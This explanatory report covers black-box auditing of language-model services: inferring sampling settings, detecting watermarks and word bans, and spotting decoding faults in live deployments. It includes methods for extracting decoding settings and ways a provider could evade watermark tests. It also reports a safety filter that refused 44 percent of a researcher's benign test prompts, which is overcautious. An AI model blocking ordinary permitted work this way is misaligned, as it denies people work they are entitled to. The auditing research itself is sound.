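To find out whether a service uses top-k or top-p, the auditor compares prompts with very different numbers of possible answers. Suppose one prompt has 10 equally likely answers and another has 100. A top-k of 8 leaves 8 answers to each. A top-p of 0.8 leaves 8 answers to the first and 80 to the second. Getting the same count on both prompts suggests top-k, and getting very different counts rules it out. The comparison can't separate the two methods at extreme settings, because k = 1 and p near 0 both amount to greedy decoding, while p = 1 and a k as large as the vocabulary both leave the distribution unchanged.

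The researchers then tried the method on ChatGPT, using four prompts and between 115 and 500 answers to each. ChatGPT's own probabilities were unavailable, so they used as a reference whichever of five GPT-3 versions gave the most similar answers. The estimates of p were 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, which average 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI could check that figure. The estimates also span 0.12, which is wide given that the researchers aimed to get within 0.05 of the true value. The spread could come from a poor reference, too few answers, or a service that didn't use one fixed p. The published method also assumes that the service leaves the temperature at 1.

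### The twenty-sided die

One of those four prompts produced the die result described earlier, in which ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers in 115 answers. With a fair die, the chance that a particular face never appears in 115 rolls is 0.95¹¹⁵, or about 0.0027, so the average number of missing faces is 20 times that, or about 0.05. Six or more faces would be missing in less than one in ten trillion sets of 115 rolls. If the answers were independent draws, ChatGPT was not giving each number an equal chance.

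The absence of six faces from 115 answers does not prove truncation. If the model gave each of those faces a probability of 0.2 percent and the service sampled from the full distribution, all six would still be missing about a quarter of the time. The estimate of p for this prompt also depended on the probabilities the researchers assumed for the faces. If all faces were equally likely, seeing 14 of them would put p between 0.65 and 0.70. The researchers instead used the uneven probabilities from a version of GPT-3 and got 0.79.

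Later work makes an uneven die more plausible than it may have seemed in 2023. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) reports the probabilities that open models of up to 8 billion parameters assign to each integer when asked for a random one. These come directly from the models' logits, so they contain no sampling error. For the range 1 to 20 with no truncation, the median instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow requests) gave the number 1 less than a ten-thousandth of the average probability for the numbers 2 to 19. The median for 20 was equally low. The number 10 received about 12 percent of an equal 1-in-20 share. At that rate, it would be missing from 115 answers about half the time. A model like this could easily omit three faces of the die even if the sampler excluded none.

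Ansari also compared how much instruction tuning and top-p sampling move a model's choices away from uniform. The measure was total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, instruction tuning increased this distance in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison, in one case from 0.135 to 0.966. Adding a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1 increased it by a median of 0.035 and never by more than 0.082. These are small open models and the prompt was not about dice, so we can't infer from the result what ChatGPT did in 2022. The result does show that missing numbers are normal even when sampling isn't truncated.

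Other researchers have found strong favourites too. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked 200 times for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78 percent of cases. With a range of 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent. Forbidding 42 only moved the favourite to 37. A counting test reveals little if one answer dominates this much.

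Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which excludes no tokens. They sent 1,000 separate requests for a single random number from each of 15 distributions. Ten of the models matched none of the distributions. Adjusting the sampler didn't fix this in the two models they tried. When they asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for a variable that should equal 1 in 70 percent of draws, its answers were equally far from the target at all four temperatures they tested between 0.2 and 1.2. An auditor would learn almost nothing about temperature from that prompt. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) likewise found that models fixed on a few numbers regardless of temperature.

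### Temperature, beam search and combined settings

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) covers temperature and beam search, which Ippolito and colleagues left out. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at each step and finally returns the one with the highest total probability. It involves no chance, so the first step in detecting it is to repeat a prompt and see whether the answer varies.

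If the output never varies, the auditor requests longer and longer completions of the same prompt. Under greedy decoding, each longer completion begins with the shorter one. Beam search can change earlier tokens as the completion gets longer. In one example, the completion began "Students opened their doors to the public", but with one more token allowed it became "Students opened their doors for the first time". The beam size, meaning the number of continuations kept, limits how unlikely the replaced tokens can be. If the model's seventh most likely token appears at some position, the beam size is at least seven. This procedure identified the decoding method correctly in all 1,000 simulated services.

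When a service uses sampling, Naseh and colleagues find the temperature T by comparing two tokens. They put the model's own probabilities for the tokens and the tokens' shares of the answers into the temperature formula from the previous section, then solve for T. This still works if the service also truncates, as long as both tokens remain, because rescaling multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the three-token example with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-k of 2, A and B appear in 88.1 and 11.9 percent of answers. The logarithm of the ratio of these shares is 2, and the logarithm of the ratio of the model's own probabilities is 1, so T is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5.

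Once the temperature is known, an auditor can estimate p from how much truncation raised the probabilities of the remaining tokens. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, A's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.731. Dividing 0.665 by 0.731 gives the remaining tokens' total probability before truncation, 0.91. Any p above 0.665 and up to 0.910 would keep the same two tokens, so the auditor needs other prompts to narrow the range.

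In tests on GPT-2 with 10,000 requests, the estimated temperature was 0.757 when the true temperature was 0.75 and top-k was 40. Top-k and top-p were harder to separate when used together, and true values of 40 and 0.8 were estimated as 35 and 0.833. Counting tokens takes more requests at low temperatures, because the rarest tokens that can still be sampled appear less often. Finding a top-k of 100 took 8,000 requests, or 20,000 at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers estimated that the worst case would take about 400,000 short requests, which would have cost between 80 cents and 40 dollars on the GPT-3 versions of the time.

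Naseh and colleagues ran every test on services they had set up themselves. Their temperature formula needs the model's own probabilities for two tokens, so strictly speaking it doesn't recover the temperature from text alone. They suggest getting these probabilities from an API that reports them, from a public model that the service is built on, or by stealing a copy of the model. The method is also easy to disrupt. When the simulated service replaced one token in ten with a random one, the method estimated a temperature of 0.92 instead of the true 0.8.

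### Attempts on newer models

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat either study on a commercial service from 2025 or 2026. The survey by Wang and colleagues still relies on Naseh and colleagues for the claim that anyone with ordinary API access can cheaply steal decoding settings.

The closest thing to a replication, *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026), uses open models. It estimates temperature from whole passages instead of repeated answers to one prompt. A reference model computes the logit of every possible token at each position in the passage. The method then searches for the temperature that makes the passage most probable under that model, known as the maximum likelihood estimate. At this temperature, the model's expected logits, summed over all positions, equal the summed logits of the tokens that actually appear.

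Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on ten 200-token texts at each of 25 temperatures, from nearly 0 to 2.4, all sampled without truncation. When the reference model was the same model that wrote the text, the estimated temperature was usually close to the true one. The method failed at very low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and at very high ones, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain.

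When the reference model was not the one that generated the text, the temperature estimates ranged from good to useless. They were often good when the two models belonged to the same family. Some reference models consistently gave estimates that were too high, and estimates made with Google's small gemma-3-1b-it for text by Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had little or no correlation with the true temperatures. An auditor who guessed the wrong model would still get an estimate, and could not tell from the estimate alone that it was wrong.

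### Why a decoding change can look like a model change

Better prompts and more requests cannot fix this, because text contains information only about the final probabilities. In the three-token example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1. Suppose one service samples at temperature 0.5, and another samples at temperature 1 from a model whose logits are twice as large on every prompt. A test that uses only text is equally likely to flag either service, so its power equals its false positive rate, however many answers the auditor collects.

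The same argument applies to other settings, because whatever a decoder does to the probabilities at each step, another model could have produced the altered probabilities directly and been sampled without any changes. In practice, this includes truncation. Truncation sets some tokens' probabilities to exactly zero, which softmax never does, but no auditor can collect enough answers to tell zero from one in a trillion. Ansari argues for computing probabilities instead of sampling, partly because a count of answers mixes the model's own probabilities with the effects of the decoder.

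The temperature estimate also produces values for text written by people, which has no temperature setting. Using a Qwen3 model as the reference, Mikhaylovskiy estimated 0.92 for Python code and 1.10 for jokes. The estimate measures how predictable a text is to the reference model, and it equals a sampler setting only if that model wrote the text.

### What could settle the question

An auditor needs information beyond the text to choose between the two explanations. The most useful information is the model's weights. If the service runs a known model without changes, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so the temperature must be 0.5. But the auditor may be trying to check the provider's claim about the weights. A provider that secretly retrained the model to put more probability on the likeliest tokens could appear to have lowered the temperature. Raw log-probabilities can also distinguish the two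 explanations, if the service reports them honestly.

Knowing that a prompt has equally likely answers would also help. Ippolito and colleagues based their intuition about truncation on this assumption, but research on random numbers shows that it rarely holds for instruction-tuned models.

A consistent pattern across prompts can be persuasive evidence even without a reference for comparison. Suppose lists of nouns, adverbs and surnames each produce exactly 40 distinct answers, and thousands of further requests add none. A top-k of 40 would explain this. A model could in principle have learned to stop at 40 every time, but it is hard to see why training would lead to that. Top-k is therefore the easiest of the three settings to infer from text. With top-p, the number of distinct answers varies between prompts, but it also varies when there is no truncation. Temperature doesn't create a cutoff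 at all.

The beam search test works by changing only the length limit, which goes to the decoder and which the model normally doesn't see. If the opening words repeatedly change with the limit, the decoder probably isn't sampling one token at a time, although the provider might have put the limit in the prompt, where the model would see it.

An auditor learns less by changing the requested temperature. If the service secretly halves every temperature, requests for 1 and 2 run at 0.5 and 1. The gaps between the tokens' log-probabilities shrink by half from the first request to the second, as they would in an honest service. The auditor can see that the setting has an effect, but can't distinguish the hidden factor from a property of the model. Some newer models also reject the temperature setting, so this test can't be run on them.

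### Caches, seeds, mixed servers and hidden reasoning

Even an auditor with the right weights can get the wrong answer, because the calculations assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ippolito and colleagues warn that a service may reuse the same random seed, which would make ordinary sampling look like greedy decoding. Cached answers would have the same effect. Adding an irrelevant reference number to each prompt may get around a cache, but it can also change the probabilities the auditor is trying to measure.

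A service may also run several configurations at once. Suppose half the requests for the three-token prompt run at temperature 0.5 and half at temperature 1. A, B and C then appear in 76.6, 18.1 and 5.3 percent of answers. The temperature formula gives 0.69 when applied to A and B, and 0.81 when applied to B and C. The service uses neither temperature. An auditor who measured both pairs precisely would notice the disagreement, but one who measured only A and B would report 0.69. Changes over time have a similar effect. The ChatGPT estimates combined answers from two accounts and from releases in December 2022 and January 2023.

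Hardware can also affect the number of distinct answers. Ansari ran the same small model on two machines at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95. Five of the 30 possible integers survived truncation on one machine and 11 on the other. Without truncation the two machines nearly agreed, so small rounding differences near the cutoff probably determined which integers were kept. An auditor who compared two such services by counting distinct answers would wrongly conclude that they used different settings.

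The method fails at its first step on reasoning models, because each visible answer follows different hidden text and repeated requests no longer draw from the same next-token distribution. With a top-k of 2, one line of reasoning might leave A and B as the possible answers, and another might leave B and C. The auditor would then see three distinct answers, so the count would no longer be a lower bound on k. The model might also pick a number during its reasoning and then copy it out with near certainty. In that case, the temperature would affect the hidden choice but barely affect the visible token.

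Ansari ran into this problem with the Qwen3 models, which reason before they answer by default. The smallest model assigned its reasoning marker a probability of 0.99965 as the first token, leaving almost no chance of a number there. Ansari turned reasoning off for the measurements. An outside auditor can do that only if the service allows it, and OpenAI doesn't allow it for GPT-6 Astra.

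## Can a hidden bias on word choice, such as a watermark, be detected?

Watermarks are the most studied hidden changes to decoding. Anyone with the provider's secret key can check whether a passage is watermarked, but an auditor without the key can only test whether the service watermarks its text at all. As the previous section explained, an auditor can't tell a constant change to the probabilities from a different model using text alone. A watermark is easier to find because its effect varies with the preceding words or the key, so the auditor can compare the service's answers with each other, without a reference.

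*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a detection test for each of three families of watermarks. The tests need only prompts and the model's text replies, so an auditor can still run them on the Claude models that reject sampling settings.

### Red-green watermarks

Before each token is generated, a red-green watermark divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The simplest version uses the previous token and a secret key to choose a pseudorandom green set, for example a quarter of the vocabulary. It then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. The key holder can reconstruct the sets and count the green tokens in a text. In this example, about a quarter of the tokens should be green if the text has no watermark.

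Suppose a model chooses one of four fruits with equal probability, and δ is 2. If "peaches" is the only green fruit, its probability rises from 25 to 71 percent. If "plums" is the only green fruit, the probability of "peaches" falls to 10 percent. The tokens that determine the split are called the context, and the same context always gives the same split, whatever comes before it.

The test asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model repeats the sentence and adds a fruit, so the digits come immediately before the choice. Gloaguen and colleagues used ten verbs and nine digits, with 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. They then took the most frequently chosen fruit and converted its share of the answers, f, to a logit:

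ln(f / (1 − f)) = x⁰/T + δ′(digit) + ε

Here x⁰ is the model's own preference for the fruit, T is the temperature, and ε is noise that varies with both the verb and the digit. δ′ is the watermark's effect, which depends only on the digit and is zero without a watermark.

To isolate δ′, the auditor subtracts each verb's median from that verb's values and flags any value more than 1.96 standard deviations above or below the median. If the digit 3 makes "peaches" unusually common after all ten verbs, that digit gets ten flags. The test statistic S is the difference between the highest and lowest number of flags for any digit. Finally, the auditor shuffles the 90 values thousands of times to see how often chance produces an S at least as large.

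### Fixed-sampling watermarks

A fixed-sampling watermark leaves the logits unchanged and replaces the sampler's random numbers with a secret list of n entries. For each answer, the provider starts at a random place in the list and uses successive entries to choose successive tokens. Each answer looks like an ordinary random draw, but the same prompt and starting place always give the same answer, so one prompt can produce at most n different answers.

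This is the coupon collector's problem again. After N requests, the chance that a particular starting place is still unused is (1 − 1/n)^N. The expected number of different answers is therefore

R(N) = n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^N)

With a key of n = 256 entries and N = 1,000 requests, each starting place has about a 2 percent chance of going unused, so the auditor should see about 251 different answers. An unwatermarked service should give close to 1,000 if the answers are long and varied. A key with 2,048 entries would give about 791, so answers would repeat even though the auditor sent fewer requests than the key has entries.

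Gloaguen and colleagues collected 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. They used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the running count of distinct continuations with the count expected if every continuation were new. The test assumes independent observations, but running counts depend on one another, so the exact p-values are unreliable. Still, 209 repeats among 1,000 passages of that length would be hard to explain by chance. Fitting the formula to the counts also estimates the key's size. For a true size of 2,048, the estimates ranged from 1,831 to 2,107 across five models.

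Repeats do not prove the presence of a watermark. A service that chose its random seeds from a pool of 256 would produce the same curve, and cached answers would also cause repeats.

### Cache-augmented watermarks

Cache-augmented watermarks also use the key and the last few tokens to alter the choice of the next token, but the service keeps a record of the contexts it has already marked. When one of those contexts appears again, the service samples from the model's ordinary probabilities. This is meant to preserve the model's overall distribution, but it also lets an auditor observe the same choice with and without the watermark.

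The auditor finds two fruits that the model chooses about equally often and tells it to write a long random string before choosing between them. The string makes it very unlikely that another user has already cached the same context. The first request caches the context, so answers to further requests follow the ordinary probabilities. For the second set of answers, the auditor repeats the request but makes sure the cache has cleared each time.

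When the strength setting α of one scheme, DiPmark, is 0.3, a choice between two fruits that is 50–50 in a repeated context becomes 20–80 in a fresh one. In 75 requests of each kind, one fruit would appear about 37 times in the repeated context and either 15 or 60 times in the fresh one. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, shows whether chance could easily produce a difference that large.

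Clearing the cache is the difficult part, and an outside auditor doesn't know whether all users share one cache or each has a separate one. The auditor has to wait for a shared cache to expire, but can fill a separate one with other requests or switch accounts.

### Results on open models and three commercial services

In their main experiments, Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model in eleven scenarios, two without a watermark and nine with one. They repeated each experiment 100 times and reported the median p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no watermark. The table shows some of the medians for Llama 2 13B.

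| Test | No watermark | Red-green, δ = 2 | Fixed-sampling, n = 2,048 | DiPmark, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 0.149 | below 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.149 |
| Fixed-sampling | 0.972 | 0.938 | below 0.001 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | 0.708 | 0.511 | 0.692 | 0.018 |

In the median results for all seven models, each test rejected the null hypothesis only for its own family of watermarks. The estimated cost at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices in November 2024 was under $3 for the red-green test, under $0.30 for the fixed-sampling test and about $0.10 for the cache-augmented test.

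A median p-value below 0.05 can hide many runs in which the test missed the watermark. On Llama 2 13B, the cache-augmented test detected DiPmark with α at 0.3 in only 56 percent of runs at the 5 percent significance level. With four more red-green settings from an appendix included, the median p-value was above 0.05 in two of the 56 combinations of model and red-green watermark, both on Qwen2-7B. Some results also conflict. For Yi1.5-9B, one table gives a detection rate of zero for three watermark settings at the 5 percent level, while another gives 100 percent for the same settings at the stricter 1 percent level.

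The researchers also ran the three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. None of the tests detected a watermark, and the lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. This doesn't prove that the services had no watermark, because each test covers only one family of watermarks and depends on assumptions about how the service works. The cache-augmented test assumed a shared cache that cleared after 1,000 seconds. If the cache had lasted a day, both sets of answers would have come from the ordinary probabilities and matched. A red-green watermark whose context reached back past the digits to the verb would not have had the same effect after all ten verbs, as its test assumed. The tests also have no guaranteed power, so a weak watermark could go unnoticed.

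### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the method Anthropic adapted for Claude, chooses tokens by a tournament. The sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each round, a candidate scores 0 or 1 depending on a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

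In the earlier three-token example, B has a probability of 0.245. If only B scores 1 in this context, B wins a single round whenever either of the two candidates is B, which raises its probability to 1 − 0.755², or 43 percent. In another context, B might score 0 and become less likely. These changes cancel out on average over possible keys, but the bias is stable within one context, so the red-green test can detect it.

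Gloaguen and colleagues confirmed this on Gemma 7B, with a median p-value below 0.001 over 100 runs. They had to match the number of digits to the length of the watermark's context, because SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token when the context before it has already appeared in the answer. For example, if the context is four tokens long and each digit is one token, "I bought 33333" contains the context "3333" twice, so the fruit that comes next is unmarked. The researchers found no watermark in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's account that it had deployed SynthID-Text only in the Gemini website and app.

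### Switching the watermark off some of the time

A provider could try to evade the tests by watermarking only some answers. On Llama 3 8B, turning the watermark off for every second request did not hide any of the red-green schemes in the experiment, because half the answers still had the same bias. The cache-augmented test did not detect the watermark in one DiPmark setting, with a median p-value of 0.058. Switching at random among three keys did not hide the red-green watermarks on the three models that Gloaguen and colleagues tried.

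Turning a fixed-sampling watermark off for individual tokens hides it better. A single unmarked token can change the rest of the answer, so that two answers that started at the same place in the key no longer match. If 5 percent of tokens are unmarked, only about 77 of 1,000 50-token answers are marked throughout. With 2,048 starting places, those 77 answers should include only one or two repeats, and the test missed the watermark, with a measured p-value of 0.65. With 256 starting places, there should be about ten repeats, and the test still detected the watermark.

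A red-green watermark can also be too weak to detect. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), a version of SynthID-Text with one key went undetected in 87 percent of trials, even with 1,000 answers per combination. A version with two keys was detected in every trial with just ten. More answers do little to help detect the one-key version because the detection threshold depends on how much the model's choices vary between combinations, and that variation does not shrink with more answers.

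### Testing Claude

When Gloaguen and colleagues tested commercial APIs, no provider had said that its API was watermarked, so they could not check whether their tests missed any watermarks. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, and the following month Desyatirikov ran the red-green test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked. This appears to be the only published test of its kind on a current service. The test did not detect a watermark in any of the first ten configurations.

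One possible reason is that the test puts the context in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. If the watermark counts contexts in the prompt as already seen, it switches off just before the model chooses a fruit. Desyatirikov built this version of SynthID-Text on an open model, Qwen2.5-3B. S was 9 with the standard watermark and 1 with the modified one, the same as with no watermark. Collecting more answers can't help because the choice is unmarked. A provider could have an innocent reason for this design, which avoids marking text that a user pasted in and asked the model to copy. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude's watermark works this way.

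Desyatirikov then tried to keep the context out of the prompt. One version of the test described the digits in words, such as "twelve copies of the digit 3", but it also gave a positive result on an open model without a watermark, because naming a digit in the instructions had changed which fruit the model preferred. Another version compared choices on two successive lines. It worked on the open model but gave positive results on both Fable and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not then list as watermarked. The instructions had affected choices even on the first line, where no context could yet have repeated.

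The final version gave the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without spaces before choosing a fruit. Only the last digit changed between requests. The planned test gave a statistically significant result for Fable but not for Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was then listed as watermarked. But the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. Fable's safety filter had refused 44 percent of requests, and it refused requests with some final digits much more often than others. A filter that removed certain answers could create the same pattern as a watermark.

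Anthropic later extended the watermark to older models, which allowed a better comparison. By 8 November it listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked, and Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again. In the table, "range" is how much the share of a model's favourite fruit varied between final digits, after adjusting for the opening words. A correlation of 1 would mean that each final digit had the same relative effect on how often the model chose kiwis as it did with Fable.

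| Model | Month tested | Listed as watermarked | Range | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

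The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence that the test was measuring a watermark. The model name and prompts were the same in both months, and the model refused no requests. Its new pattern also resembled Fable's, as it would if the two models shared a key. The size of Fable's effect is much weaker evidence, because an open model without a watermark had a range of 0.59 on the same kind of prompt.

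Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark with shared keys most plausibly explains the pattern on Fable. Some doubt remains because Haiku 4.5 showed almost no effect after Anthropic listed it as watermarked, and nobody has explained why. Anthropic also did not say whether it had changed anything else about how it served the older models.

Anthropic has a detector that uses the secret key. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators and independent researchers, but Desyatirikov did not have access. The detector could show whether the answers carry the mark, but it would not prove that the mark caused the change in fruit choices.

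OpenAI's opt-in text watermark could make a cleaner experiment possible. In an update of 5 October to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said it would extend its marking of AI content to text in the EU, to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), API customers worldwide can turn the watermark on for some models, and it is off by default. An auditor could therefore run the same test on the same model with the watermark on and off, without waiting two months. If the pattern appeared with the setting both on and off, the auditor would have reason to suspect an undisclosed watermark.

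### Who added the watermark

Even a convincing test result does not show which company added the watermark. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes a method that needs no logits. It requests several continuations from a model, scores each with a secret key and returns the one with the highest score. An intermediary could use this method to watermark another company's model. Several companies in a chain could each add a mark with their own key and later detect it. To find out who added a mark, the auditor would have to query the provider directly, as with settings that an intermediary drops.

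The watermark might come from the model's training rather than from the sampler. Bahri and Wieting cite research showing that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. An outsider with only the text could not tell a learned watermark from one added by the sampler.

### Bans and constant preferences

The three tests would miss a simple ban on a word. If a provider banned "plums" everywhere, the model in the red-green test would choose among the other three fruits, and its choices still wouldn't depend on the digit. In the fixed-sampling test, it could write 1,000 different stories without using the word. The cache-augmented test would find the same probabilities in fresh and repeated contexts.

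The tests would miss a constant preference for the same reason. A bias that always favours "peaches" only increases x⁰ in the red-green formula, and subtracting each verb's median removes it. Gloaguen and colleagues did not try the tests on bans or constant preferences, but the way the tests work implies that they would miss both. A test that responded to a constant preference would also flag any unwatermarked model that favours peaches.

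Copying is a better way to look for a ban. The auditor repeatedly asks the model to copy a list of fruits and checks whether one is always missing. If the model normally copies each word correctly 99 percent of the time, it would almost never omit the same word from all 20 of 20 answers by chance. Consistent omission therefore shows that something is suppressing the word, but the cause could be the model's training or a filter on the finished answer. Raw log-probabilities, where the API returns them, could rule out training.

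The copying test can also miss a ban, because the provider bans tokens and the same word can often be written with different ones. If a single token for "plums" is banned, the model might still produce the word from "pl" and "ums". The text would look normal, but an API that listed the tokens would show the unusual split.

Outsiders can detect a constant preference for certain words only by comparing the service's output with raw log-probabilities, output from a trusted copy of the weights, or earlier answers from the same service.

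Some biases may apply only in certain situations. For example, a provider might favour one brand when users ask for shopping advice. Prompts about digits and fruit would never trigger this bias, however many the auditor sent.

### Sampling that hinders copying

Antidistillation sampling also changes token probabilities, but it does so to try to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It favours tokens that are still plausible but would make the answers less useful as training data.

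The watermark tests would probably miss this as well. The red-green test looks for an effect that stays the same when the verb changes, but this adjustment depends on the whole text so far, so a digit that makes one fruit more likely after "I bought" may not do so after "I ate". The sampler still uses fresh random numbers, so the fixed-sampling test would find no unusual repeats. The adjustment also stays on when a context is repeated, so fresh and repeated contexts give the same results.

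If the provider honestly reported raw log-probabilities, an auditor could detect the bias, because the favoured tokens would appear more often than their reported probabilities imply. Without those log-probabilities, the auditor would need the original weights.

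## Do outsiders notice when decoding changes in a live service?

In August 2025, two faults in Anthropic's decoding layer changed the text its customers received. The customers had no warning, so the episode shows what people notice without help. Anthropic described both faults on 17 September 2025, along with a third that sent requests to the wrong servers.

| Fault | Began | Claude models | Ended |
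|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 to 18 September, as the fix reached each platform |
| Rare tokens received a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| The likeliest token sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

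### What users saw and what engineers found

Users began to complain in early August that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints continued and became more frequent, and the company opened an investigation in late August. Some users reported obvious symptoms, such as the stray Thai characters mentioned earlier or a glaring syntax error in code, but the other two faults didn't produce such clear symptoms.

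The fault that dropped the most likely token had a long history. To save time, the software that ran Claude on Google's TPU chips used an approximate top-k search, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but allows some errors among the least likely. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token occasionally went missing at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, two steps that should have picked the same token as most likely could pick different ones, and the most likely token was dropped.

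The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. With certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, the approximate search returned completely wrong results. If the search dropped A for the three-token prompt, 73 percent of answers would be B and 27 percent would be C. The bug appeared and disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, including whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

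Anthropic had checks that might have caught these problems. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, reviewed some answers by hand, and released changes to a small group first. These checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not affect the score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

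The company could consult its deployment records and reverse one change at a time. For the top-k bug, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which isolated the faulty step. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The company also reversed it on Opus 3 because users of that model reported problems that fitted the bug.

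The routing fault made the evidence harder to interpret. It sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long prompts. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. Some users therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. By then Sonnet 4 users were exposed to two faults and perhaps all three.

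The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Customers could not have tested that denial from the model's answers alone, because a deliberate change and an accident can produce the same text.

The repair was also a small change to decoding. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k search and warned that this might change which tokens near the top-p cutoff were included, so a few users might want to adjust their top-p. It also disclosed that it typically sets this cutoff at 0.99 or 0.999.

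### How many requests it takes to notice a rare fault

An auditor who sent 100 independent requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August would have had a 45 percent chance of never reaching a wrong server. In the worst hour, that chance would have been about 3 in 100 million. But with sticky routing, 100 messages in one conversation are far from independent, so two auditors could have gotten opposite results.

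The auditor must also recognise an altered answer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call an answer a "tell" if it looks sufficiently unlike the honest service's answers. Suppose a fault alters a share ε of answers, an altered answer is a tell with probability q, and honest answers almost never are. To keep the chance of seeing no tell below δ, the auditor needs about

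m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. If one answer in 500 contained stray Thai characters, 1,500 requests would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

A fault that only makes a common event more common is much harder to find. Suppose 10 percent of unaltered answers and 50 percent of altered answers open with the same word. If the fault alters one answer in 500, the overall rate rises from 10 percent to 10.08 percent. Detecting that with a 5 percent false positive rate and 95 percent power takes about 1.5 million requests. If ε is the fraction of answers altered, the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a fault that leaves an obvious sign. Claude has millions of users, so a few were likely to see the stray characters even if the fault was rare, but no single user could have measured a small shift in word frequencies.

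Zhang and colleagues measured how the share of substituted answers affects detection by their method, IRIS, which looks for intermediaries that secretly answer some requests with a different model. They mixed real answers from pairs of models and ran the test on 80 answers at a time. For pairs that differed enough to pass a preliminary check, IRIS flagged 85 percent of streams when 30 percent of the answers came from the wrong model. It flagged 30 percent of streams when that share was 10 percent, and 11 percent when it was 5 percent. Anthropic's misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4, which was presumably a smaller change than switching models, and for most of August they were well below 5 percent of the total.

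### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Waiting for complaints is a slow way to find a fault, and a comparison with a reference can be much more sensitive. The test by Gao and colleagues that flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints is called *model equality testing*. Its null hypothesis is that the service and the reference give the same distribution of answers to every prompt. Write K for the similarity of two answers. The test statistic is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and its square is

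MMD² = (average K between two service answers) + (average K between two reference answers) − 2 × (average K between one of each)

If the distributions match, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

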